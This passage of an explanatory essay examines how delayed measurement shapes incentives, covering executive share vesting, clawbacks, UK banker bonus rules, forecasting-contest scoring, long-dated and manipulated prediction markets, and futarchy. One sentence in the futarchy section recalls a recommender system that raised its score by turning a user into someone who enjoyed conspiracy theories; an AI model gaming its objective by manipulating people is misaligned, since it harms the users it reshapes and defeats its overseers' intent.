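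Even if the estimate is right, it applies to companies where shareholders had already asked for long-term pay. Flammer and Bansal think those companies resemble other large US companies with activist shareholders, but not necessarily all public companies. The proposals also covered several kinds of pay, so boards can't use the study to tell whether five years is better than three.

### What longer vesting costs

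The theory of the best payment date implies that an impatient employee needs more money to accept a longer wait. If an executive discounts future pay by ten percentage points a year more than the company does, a bonus delayed by another three years has to be about a third larger to be worth the same to the executive. A risk-averse executive will want even more, because chance changes in the share price accumulate. If the price typically varies by 30% in a year, and each year's changes are independent of the others, it varies by about 60% over four years and 79% over seven. Most of that variation is unrelated to what the executive did in the first year.

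Longer vesting can even encourage short-termism. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) models a chief executive whom the board may replace before the options vest. An executive who is fired would lose the unvested options, so they have a strong reason to produce good results soon, and they have more to lose when more options are unvested. Edmans also warns that long vesting can make executives too cautious.

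Pressure to produce short-term results also has some benefits. Some economists see it as a way to stop managers from spending shareholders' money on pet projects. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2022) estimates that this effect raises a company's value by about 1%. But the pressure also reduces research, and research benefits other companies and the public as well as the company that pays for it. So a vesting period that is best for shareholders may still be too short for everyone else.

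### The last years in office

An executive who is about to retire has little future pay to lose if later results suffer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trick raises this year's measured performance by 10 and lowers it by 7 in each of the next two years. An executive whose pay depends equally on every year's performance loses 4 overall by using the trick if they stay at least two more years, gains 3 if they leave after next year, and gains 10 if this is their final year.

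Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, work out the best contract for a company in this position. Pay that depends on performance at a certain date encourages effort on that date and discourages earlier manipulation whose damage would show by then, but it encourages new manipulation on that date. The best contract starts with strong long-term incentives and lets them vest faster as retirement approaches. Pay then becomes very sensitive to current performance, so manipulation increases in the final years. Marinovic and Varas cite Dechow and Sloan, who argued in an older study that chief executives tend to cut research near the end of their tenure.

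A company can reduce the problem by letting shares continue to vest after the executive leaves. In the example, counting two years of results after retirement would turn the final-year gain of 10 back into a loss of 4. In 2019, the US Council of Institutional Investors recommended a similar approach, in which shares might start vesting after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive has left.

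Marinovic and Varas find that the best contract includes such pay, but not enough of it to eliminate manipulation. A retired executive can no longer improve the results but still bears the risk that they will be bad, and the company has to pay the executive for bearing that risk, so allowing some manipulation can cost the company less than preventing all of it.

The date can also depend on performance. In their model, good results bring vesting forward and bad results delay it, which lets the company adjust long-term incentives without changing the reward for current effort. Companies increasingly use such conditions. But if the condition is a target for reported earnings, an executive may be able to bring the vesting date forward by cutting investment. To rule this out as an explanation of their results, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen repeated their analysis without performance-based grants and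 still found the investment cuts.

### Taking pay back

A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already given an executive, even one who has since left. It lengthens the measurement lag but not the payment delay, because later news can still reduce the amount after the executive has been paid.

How well a clawback works depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose an executive could earn a $100,000 bonus honestly or $120,000 with a trick, but would have to return the entire $120,000 if the company found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the trick is still worth $108,000 on average. Honesty pays better only when the chance is above one in six, assuming the executive cares only about the average.

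The company also has to prove its case and recover the money, which the executive may have spent. Cancelling shares that haven't vested yet is easier. Clawback works better against misconduct than against bad judgement. A false entry in the accounts may give the company a clear reason to demand repayment, while an executive who cut research or customer service can usually argue that the decision was reasonable at the time.

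### Longer and then shorter waits in the UK

In 2018 the UK's revised Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum vesting period for executives' shares from three years to five. In the earlier example, this change lowers ω from a third to a fifth. The US studies suggest that it should somewhat reduce investment cuts and badly timed buybacks, but none tested the British change.

The UK has since moved in the opposite direction for senior bankers. Banks have to defer part of a senior banker's bonus, which gives risky decisions time to go wrong before the banker receives all the money. Under the previous rules, some senior managers waited up to seven years for the full deferred amount, and nothing vested until the third year. A retention period of 6 to 12 months then applied, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

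In November 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority proposed a minimum bonus deferral period of five years for senior managers and four for other staff whose decisions create significant risk. The final rules, published on 15 October 2025, set the minimum at four years for both groups and allow senior managers' bonuses to vest in instalments from the time of the award, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*.

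The maximum and average waits have both roughly halved. A deferred bonus that vested in equal parts from the third year to the seventh had an average wait of five years, plus the retention period. One that vests in equal parts over the first four years has an average wait of two and a half years. The first part can now vest after one year, when many bad loans would still look healthy.

The regulators wanted simpler rules that would help banks keep talented staff and make the UK economy more competitive, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* quotes Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, as saying the change would "cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures" that had contributed to the 2008 crisis. The regulators also strongly encouraged banks to link bonuses more closely to failures in risk management. They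 therefore relied less on waiting and more on judging the banker's conduct directly, which can work only if someone notices the risk within the shorter period.

The new rules took effect on 16 October 2025 and apply to performance years that begin after that date. For banks that use the calendar year, the rules first became compulsory in 2026, although banks could choose to apply some of the changes to 2025 bonuses and to older awards that hadn't yet vested. It is too early to know whether bankers have changed their behaviour, since a risky loan made in 2026 may not fail until after the whole bonus has vested.

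## Forecasting questions that resolve years later

A risky bank loan usually succeeds or fails within a few years, but nobody can check a forecast about 2060 until then, by which time the forecaster may have retired or died. Governments and charities still want such forecasts, so researchers have looked for ways to reward forecasters before the outcome is known.

In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probability of events, such as a prime minister leaving office by June. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser scores the forecasts and often gives prizes or titles to the people with the best scores. The organiser wants honest, well-researched estimates and uses the score as a proxy for them.

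### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. A common one is the quadratic rule, which dates from 1950:

Score = 1 − (y − x)²

Here y is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Many platforms use only the squared error, called the Brier score, where lower is better.

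Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting 70% scores 0.91 if it happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.79. Reporting 90% scores 0.99 or 0.19, for an expected score of 0.75. In general, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers the expected score by d².

If the score arrives in ten years whatever happens, honesty still pays best, although an impatient forecaster may not bother to do any research.

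### Why a first prize rewards extreme forecasts

Most tournaments rank participants and reward those at the top instead of paying people according to their scores, which changes the best strategy. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) with one event, one prize and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects the second to report 90%.

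| First forecaster's report | Expected quadratic score | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.84 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.82 | 80% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 80% |

A forecaster who reports honestly wins only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting more than 90% slightly lowers the forecaster's expected accuracy but guarantees a win if the event happens.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, described modelling both the games and the entries other competitors were likely to submit. Landgraf then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

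Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of every possible result. In a five-question tournament against 30 others, this forecaster reached the top three 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one forecast and 17.3% after distorting two. In a separate simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, honest experts reached the top five less often than unskilled forecasters who got lucky.

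Asking more questions reduces the role of luck. In the first simulation, a forecaster gained much less by distorting one forecast once the tournament had about ten questions. But if the questions take years to resolve, the organiser has to wait that long for enough results.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. Their remedy is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

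1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

In the example, the first forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 95%. Honest reporting is again the better strategy, but only by about one percentage point, and the winner is almost random. A second version runs a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But the organiser can't name the winner until every event has resolved, so one ten-year question would delay the prize for ten years.

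*WOMAC* (2025) attributes the incentive to misreport in forecasting contests to noise in outcomes rather than to contests themselves. An event with an 80% chance either happens or doesn't, so a forecaster who said 100% often outscores one who said 80%. If organisers could score people against the true probability, picking the highest scorer would reward honesty under a wide range of assumptions about what forecasters believe. They can't observe that probability, so the proposed mechanism estimates it from the other experts' predictions.

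### When a question closes early

Some questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen found that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open and related platforms rewarded exaggerated forecasts on these questions, because they averaged each forecaster's squared error over the time the question was open.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports y for those two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected error of

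0.1 × (1 − y)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × y²

The expected penalty is smallest when y is about 74%, so someone who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%. This happens because the evaluation window is much shorter when a high forecast turns out to be right. Giving those two weeks the same weight, 2/52, whether or not the question closes early makes 10% the best report.

Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started too high, as we would expect from this incentive, although they doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately. The company behind Good Judgment Open told them that it already knew about the flaw and used a proper scoring rule on its in-house platform for its best forecasters.

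Fixing the formula doesn't stop an impatient forecaster from misreporting when one answer takes longer to resolve than the other. On another platform, one of the top forecasters commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies that a "yes" would soon earn a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when they probably wouldn't care about the score any more. Suppose a forecaster like this believes the probability of "yes" is 10% and gives a late "no" a tenth of the weight of an early "yes". Under the quadratic rule, their best report is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%.

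### Why distant payouts distort prices

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast. At 5% interest a year, $1 in five years is worth 78 cents today. A contract that pays in five years on an event with a 95% chance is therefore worth 0.95 × 78, or about 74 cents. If it traded at that price, someone who read the price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 21 percentage points.

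The price could also be higher, because betting against the event ties up money too. A trader who bets against it at a price of p puts up 1 − p and receives $1 if the event doesn't happen. A 5% chance of receiving $1 in five years is worth 4 cents today, so the bet is attractive only above 96 cents. A trader who believes the event has a 95% chance of happening therefore has no reason to trade between 74 and 96 cents.

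*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) explains why a long wait for resolution tends to push prices towards 50%. Suppose that traders need a 10% return to make the wait worthwhile. When the price is 80 cents, only people who think the event at least 88% likely will buy, and only those who think it less than 78% likely will sell. The delay therefore keeps out buyers whose estimates are up to 8 points above the price, but it keeps out sellers only if their estimates are within 2 points below it. If estimates cluster around a single value, more buyers than sellers usually drop out, and the price falls.

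For unlikely events the effect reverses, and prices are too high. Suppose everyone knew that an event due in five years was impossible, yet the contract traded at 20 cents. Betting against it would turn 80 cents into $1, a gain of 25%, while a savings account paying 5% a year would gain 28% over the same period. Prices in long-dated markets on rare disasters could therefore look alarming simply because nobody wants to lock up money to correct them.

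Page and Clemen tested this on 1,787 markets from the former exchange Intrade, with more than 500,000 transactions. Most of these markets lasted over a month.

| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | How often it happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. Other causes, such as traders' liking for long shots or a lack of early information, may also have contributed. The model can't explain why people traded distant contracts at prices close to $0 or $1, which traders motivated only by profit would have avoided. Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

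In the later half of the data, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below would have earned 9.55% on average. A trader with a discount rate of 25% a year would have gained nothing from it. This fits the idea that the bias persisted because correcting it took too long to be worthwhile.

An obvious way to correct the bias in long-dated prices is to pay interest on the money that traders put up. Intrade paid a bank rate on balances over $20,000, and its long-dated prices were still biased. This wasn't a clean test, because smaller accounts received nothing and Page and Clemen didn't compare them with larger ones.

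Ordinary bank interest may also be too low to remove the distortion completely, because it would have to match what traders could otherwise earn. A trader who can make 2% on each of five successive short bets gains more than 10% in the time one long bet would take. A trader who could earn 15% a year elsewhere would pay at most 47 cents for the five-year contract on the 95% event if their stake earned no interest, and at most 55 cents if it earned 5%.

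### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, doesn't require waiting for the event. Forecasters predict what other skilled forecasters will say, and the organiser scores them on how close they come. The measurement lag falls from decades to the time it takes to collect the forecasts. As with foresight approval in AI training, the score doesn't depend on the outcome.

*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why asking several teams to guess each other's answers without seeing them might reward accuracy. If every team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best guess of their answers is its own best estimate of the truth.

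Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to it. These forecasters were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions that had answers. We can't tell from this result whether the method works as well for events decades away, where forecasters have had much less chance to learn from their mistakes.

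The score rewards agreement, which can differ from accuracy. Suppose a well-known report puts some risk at 10%, and one forecaster has private evidence that it is 30%. If that forecaster expects the other team to say 10%, answering 10% will give the best expected score, and the evidence never reaches the organiser. A whole group can share a mistake this way, even if nobody intends to game the score.

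Forecasters could also agree in advance to answer 50% to everything, which would earn them perfect scores for no work. An organiser can make this harder by keeping the teams apart and by mixing in questions that will resolve soon. The short-term questions would expose teams that always answer 50%, but they would be less useful against a team that worked honestly on the questions it expected someone to check and copied the conventional answer on the rest.

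Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They also suggest scoring people on how well they predict which explanations and policies other forecasters will find convincing. In their view, the method would be worthwhile even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead, because better decisions in those years could save many lives.

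### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A market can also pay people without waiting for an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one that works as follows:

1. The first participant reports a probability.
2. Each later participant sees the earlier reports, adds their own information and reports a new probability.
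3. After every report, the market ends with some fixed chance, such as 10%.
4. When it ends, the organiser pays all but a few of the participants according to how close their reports were to the final one.

The last report stands in for the truth because the person who made it had seen the most information. Since the market can end at any time, participants don't know whose report will count. If q is the final probability and y is a participant's own, the payment is

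q · ln(y) + (1 − q) · ln(1 − y)

plus any fixed amount that the organiser adds to keep it positive. A participant's best report is the average value they expect q to take. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 30% chance and expects later evidence either to raise this to 60%, with a chance of one in three, or to lower it to 15%. The average of the possible final reports is 20 + 10 = 30%, so the best report is the one they believe.

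This argument works only if the later participants are honest. With the formula above, people who honestly agree on 30% each receive −0.61. If they all report 100% instead, they each receive 0, the highest possible payment, regardless of the truth. Each person does best by being honest when the others are honest, but a group that can coordinate does better by claiming a certainty its members don't have. Researchers have found similar problems in many other schemes that pay people for agreeing with each other.

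An ordinary market that settled on its own final price would be even more fragile. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what its contracts are worth. The review also discusses a prediction market on whether scientific experiments would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how they would have traded if they had known the final prices would determine their pay.

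Srinivasan and colleagues note that their design can also handle questions with verifiable answers. Researchers could therefore run it on short-range questions, allow participants to communicate, and see how often they coordinate.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

None of these substitutes helps much if nobody can foresee the event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both papers on reciprocal scoring, became known for identifying "superforecasters", people whose predictions were consistently better than others'. Most of their success came on questions that resolved within about a year, such as how far Spanish bond yields would rise during the euro crisis.

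Tetlock's group has also checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range skill seems possible on some subjects, but these two were unusually favourable. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, so a forecaster who predicts no change is usually right.

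The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters and subject experts about dangers up to 2100. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by then a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were far too low, but this one result doesn't show which group is closer on extinction.

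Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle that either. If humanity survives, the squared error will be 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and 0.0036 for one of 6%, a tiny difference that is little evidence of which was more reasonable. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to receive the better score. A forecaster who cares only about their score should therefore report 0%, whatever they believe. This is the reverse of the antitrust question, where the forecaster ignored the late "no" and had a reason to exaggerate the chance of a "yes".

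### Forecasters who change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters only observe events. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers forecasters who can also cause them. A market on terrorist attacks could give someone a reason to carry one out, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch on time could reward sabotage.

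Suppose a company pays each employee $100 times their quadratic score for predicting whether a product will launch on time. An employee who reports a 10% chance of success gets $19 if the product is on time and $99 if it is late, so they earn $80 more if they delay the launch. The company can remove this incentive by paying everyone another $100 if the launch is on time, which gives the employee $119 for success and $99 for failure. Honest reporting is still best, because the extra $100 doesn't depend on the report.

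This bonus is expensive because it has to go to every employee who might cause a delay, whereas a market can share one fixed sum among all its traders. Shi and colleagues prove that with n participants, removing the incentive for harm can cost roughly n times as much in the worst case. They don't try to prevent every kind of influence. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) explains that they count working harder to finish a product early as desirable.

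Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, may lead customers to withdraw their money. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. The quadratic rule gives an honest forecaster an expected score of 0.75 when the chance of failure is 50%, but 0.91 when it is either 10% or 90%. The forecaster therefore gains by making the outcome more predictable, and gains as much by making failure likely as by making it unlikely. Chan also constructs a simple class of scoring rules that avoids this problem.

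Some outcomes are easy to change. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. Tangermann reported for Futurism that Armstrong said on the call he had been following the market. Nothing in these reports suggests that he had placed a bet, but anyone who knew his plan could have profited from it.

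A trader who plans to sell early can profit without changing the outcome. In 2017 an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow. Sempere and Lawsen quote a report that the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Someone who bought at the bottom could have made a profit within hours, more than a year before the election. The person behind the poll may only have wanted attention, but long-dated markets allow this kind of profit, much as early vesting lets an executive sell shares before the damage shows.

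The best-documented recent case involves a very short measurement lag. In February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of these periods. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even and a small push was most likely to decide it. In these nearly even bets, about a quarter of the price change reversed within ten seconds, as expected if traders were pushing the price and not responding to news.

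Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the periods that looked manipulated and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious periods. The researchers identified manipulators by their profits, so some may just have been lucky, but the price reversals don't depend on this method.

Polymarket's longer, fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way, but order flow rose by only about 7% at the end, with no detectable effect on the price. Over a longer period, ordinary trading moves Bitcoin further from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result.

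In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The researchers' method flagged 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Some decline was likely because the researchers had selected these accounts for their earlier profits, but the unusual order flow also largely disappeared. Traders didn't seem to respond by spreading their orders over the whole minute.

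Longer contracts and averaging windows worked here because the manipulation was temporary and expensive to sustain. Averaging would do less to counter an action with permanent effects. For example, someone who bets that a law will pass within ten years has ten years to lobby for it, and a law passed because of that lobbying would still count as a "yes".

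## Decision markets that pay out on measured welfare

A decision market uses traders' bets to decide whether to adopt a law, unlike an ordinary betting market, where people can lobby for the law they bet on but their bets don't decide whether it passes. Traders forecast what will happen with the law and without it, and a rule fixed in advance bases the decision on the difference between the two prices. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed governing a whole country this way and named the system futarchy.

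### From a vote on values to a payout

Futarchy leaves values to voters and questions of fact to traders. A decision takes five steps:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+. It might combine national income with lifespan, leisure, happiness and the environment.
2. Someone proposes a policy, probably for a fee.
3. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay according to the future welfare score. Trades in one market count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.
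4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law. The exchange cancels every trade in the other market and returns the money.
5. Official agencies later measure welfare, and the remaining contracts pay out.

Suppose a contract pays $1 for each point of the welfare score. A trader who expects a score of 104 if the government builds a new port buys a contract in the "port" market for $101. If the government doesn't build the port, the trader gets the $101 back. If it does and the score is 104, the trader gains $3. Because the trader loses nothing if the government rejects the port, the price reflects what people expect if the port goes ahead. People dispute whether such prices show what the port would cause, but that dispute isn't about delay.

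The trader doesn't have to wait for the measurement, because they can sell the contract once the government has approved the port. Lizka V (2021), in *Issues with futarchy*, a critical review written at Rethink Priorities, therefore calls it a misconception that traders would ignore a policy whose effects start in fifteen years. A trader can be paid within days even if welfare is measured decades later. But the sale price depends on what the next buyer expects. It stays close to the policy's real prospects only if some people are willing to hold the contract until the measurement, or care what the final holders will receive.

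### How far ahead the score reaches

Hanson's simplest version of GDP+ is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, discounted by a few percent a year. The square root makes an extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer. With a discount rate of 3%, the effective horizon is about 34 years. The first four years carry 11% of the total weight, the first twenty carry 45%, and the years after the first century carry 5%.

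Nobody can finish measuring an endless series, so Hanson suggests two alternatives. The score could cover the next twenty years and then add a term for welfare "as it will be officially defined twenty years hence". Or it could combine this year's welfare with next year's official figure for total welfare, which would depend on the following year's figure. For a smaller trial, in which markets would set a central bank's interest rate, Hanson suggests taking each quarter's growth rate, subtracting the unemployment and inflation rates, and adding up the results over ten years.

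Traders would be reluctant to lock up cash for so long. Hanson proposes that they bet with assets that keep growing, such as shares in a stock index fund, so that winners are paid in more shares.

### Two policies and the length of the window

The choice of measurement window can decide which policy the market favors. In a hypothetical example, policy A adds 3 points to welfare in its first year and subtracts 1 point in every later year. Policy B adds nothing for two years and then adds 1 point a year. The government can adopt only one, and traders forecast the effects of both correctly.

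| Years counted | Total for policy A | Total for policy B | Markets choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 10 | −6 | 8 | B |

Better forecasting can't prevent the wrong choice here, because with a two-year window, even traders who know exactly what will happen in year ten make money by favouring A.

The measurement lag can change the result without a longer window. If the agencies count only the third year, B wins by 2 points, even though the tie in the table comes from a measurement on the same date. But counting only a late year would also favor a policy that ruined the first two years for the sake of the third. Discounting over an endless future avoids both problems. B then wins as long as the discount factor is above about 0.65 a year, and Hanson's discount rate of a few percent corresponds to a factor of roughly 0.97.

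A short window does less damage if the government can reverse its decisions. Suppose traders choose A and, a year later, approve a proposal to repeal it and adopt B. If the repeal stops A's losses, then by year ten the country has gained 3 points from A and 7 from B, more than it would have gained from B alone. If A's losses continue after the repeal, as they might with pollution, the total is only 1. Lizka V also accepts that later policies can correct some mistakes but not others, such as the release of a harmful technology.

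### A score that rises without welfare

Hanson concedes that futarchy would select for errors in the measure as well as for real welfare. The traders' contracts pay on the measured score, which is real welfare plus an error. Suppose one policy adds 5 points of real welfare and the agencies measure it correctly. Another adds 2 points but makes the score 4 points too high. The market would choose the second policy because it raises the score by 6 points instead of 5, even if every trader knew about the error.

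The decision depends on the difference between two prices, so an error that is the same under both policies cancels out. A noisy but unbiased statistic therefore does less harm than a precise one that a policy can bias.

Critics have described ways to raise a welfare measure without improving welfare. Lizka V points out that if the measure included a survey in which people rate their lives from 1 to 10, companies could bribe the pollsters or run campaigns to change what people mean by a 7. Lizka V also imagines a law that makes people spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills to raise GDP. GDP doesn't count gifts, but a law that made neighbours pay each other to cook dinner would raise it. In *What a Futarchy should maximize* (2005), Peter McCluskey proposes life expectancy instead, and admits that it would create pressure to keep brain-dead patients' hearts beating and to restrict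 skiing.

*Futarchy Details* (Hanson, 2024) describes a similar flaw in a measure with a long window. Hanson imagines an organisation that tries to maximise the capital people invest in it over the next twenty years. It has $100 so far, and someone offers $1 more in return for 60% of the ownership. If the deal doesn't affect other investments, it raises the score by a dollar, so traders should approve it. Extending the window to forty years wouldn't change that. Fear of further deals might deter investors and so lead traders to reject the offer, but Hanson isn't confident that it would. One possible remedy is an early rule that forbids such transfers.

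Hanson's general reply is that companies already use imperfect measures to pay chief executives and salespeople, and that the problems often seem manageable. The studies of vesting shares and year-end sales show that companies survive such gaming, but that it does them some harm. A national government would have more at stake, and its citizens couldn't get out by selling shares, as a company's investors can.

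Broadening the measure would help with harms it leaves out. Hanson argues that it can include things hard to measure, such as the beauty of city centres, because traders, unlike most employees, don't much mind a noisy score. Several independent commissions could rank the cities, and the measure could use the median ranking. Lizka V sees a trade-off, since "hard" measures such as GDP leave out much of what people value, while subtler ones are easier to manipulate.

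### What waiting does to the errors

Whether a longer window reduces an error depends on how the error develops. The next table compares an honest policy, which adds 1.2 points of real welfare a year, with three invented policies that add none.

| Policy | Score after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| A subsidy makes people buy next year's car this year | 4 | 0 | 0 |
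| Parents swap unpaid childcare for paid childcare, which GDP counts | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Officials win control of the statistics agency and inflate the score by 3 a year from year six | 0 | 0 | 15 |

As in the earlier example of honest work, cosmetic actions and tampering, the winner depends on the measurement date. The car subsidy wins at one year, the honest policy at five and the officials at ten. The childcare policy scores five-sixths as much as the honest policy on every date. That kind of error comes from the definition of welfare, so changing the date can't remove it.

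Hanson proposes several safeguards against capture of the agencies that measure welfare. Markets couldn't approve a policy that substantially changes how welfare is measured, and several agencies would collect similar data, with the median result counting as official. But budgets and appointments can weaken an agency without any formal proposal, and the median protects against this much better over a short lag than over a long one. Suppose each of three agencies has an independent 2% chance a year of falling under permanent political control. After five years, the chance that at least two are captured is about 3%, compared with 10% for a single agency. After twenty years, it is 26%, compared with 33%.

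The definition of welfare also changes over time. Hanson would settle old bets under the old definitions, so the agencies would have to keep publishing a score for every definition on which someone still holds a contract. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, he gives this as a reason to change the official measure rarely. With a longer measurement window, an outdated definition determines payouts for longer.

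Hanson proposes a veto to guard against mistakes in the definition of welfare. A policy would have to raise welfare as defined today, and a second market could block it if that market predicted that the policy would lower welfare as defined in, say, a year. Anyone who spotted a loophole could then bet that the representatives would close it within the year, which would stop the policy before it took effect. The veto uses later judgement about the definition without waiting decades to measure the policy's results. It also gives an advantage to representatives who know privately how the definition will change, but Hanson thinks this drawback may be worth accepting.

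Part of the twenty-year score with a final term depends on a definition that nobody has written yet, so future representatives could correct today's oversights. But a policy could also raise the score by changing who those representatives are or what voters want, just as the recommender system raised its score by turning Bob into someone who enjoyed conspiracy theories. Hanson advises caution about letting markets approve policies that change the political process used to produce the definition.

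### Long horizons and slow feedback

Lizka V argues that futarchy would make long horizons harder to handle, partly because people forecast twenty-year effects less well than five-year ones, and partly because few traders are patient. Lizka V thinks a policy that raised welfare for twenty years and then lowered it for the next hundred would probably pass, since its supporters would collect their winnings before welfare fell.

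With Hanson's endless score, whether traders should approve the policy depends on the discount rate. If the yearly gain and the yearly loss are the same size, traders who foresee everything should reject the policy at a discount rate of 3% and approve it at 4%. Both rates fit Hanson's description of "a few percent". The discount rate chosen in defining welfare would thus determine the decision before any betting began.

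Even with a well-chosen rate, traders have little reason to wait many years for a small gain, as in other long-dated markets. Lizka V gives the example of a price that is 10% wrong. If the bet pays out in twenty years, traders who bet with index-fund shares would still earn the fund's return, but correcting the price would add only about 0.5% a year.

Sunil Suri, another critic, doubted that a market could forecast a policy's effects fifteen years ahead. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that any method of choosing policies for their long-term consequences has to estimate those consequences, and asks why futarchy should do worse than the alternatives. Lizka V partly agrees, calling Hanson's reply the strongest objection to the argument about long horizons, but expects futarchy to be at least somewhat worse. The reply works well against the complaint that the future is hard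 to predict. It is weaker on incentives, because a salaried civil servant, unlike a trader, doesn't need a return on money locked up for twenty years to give honest advice.

Hanson gives a similar answer to the charge that futarchy would build Goodhart's law into government. He argues that politicians already try to maximise votes, and that every system has some measure that decides who wins. That is true, but voters can punish a trick after seeing its results, by standards they didn't announce beforehand, whereas traders' contracts have to pay on the definition in force when they made the bet. But voters usually judge a government after four or five years, which is also too soon to see most long-term effects. Hanson acknowledged in his paper that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions. Most studies that favour prediction markets cover short periods.

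No bet pays out if a catastrophe destroys everyone, so traders have no reason to price in the risk. Hanson suggests that the official welfare measure could include estimates of how likely destruction had been in the period just past. A government that took a 10% risk of human extinction and got lucky would then receive a lower score. Lizka V similarly suggests having a panel or second market estimate the chance of a global catastrophe in the next hundred years. Either way, part of the score would be an expert judgement instead of a measured result.

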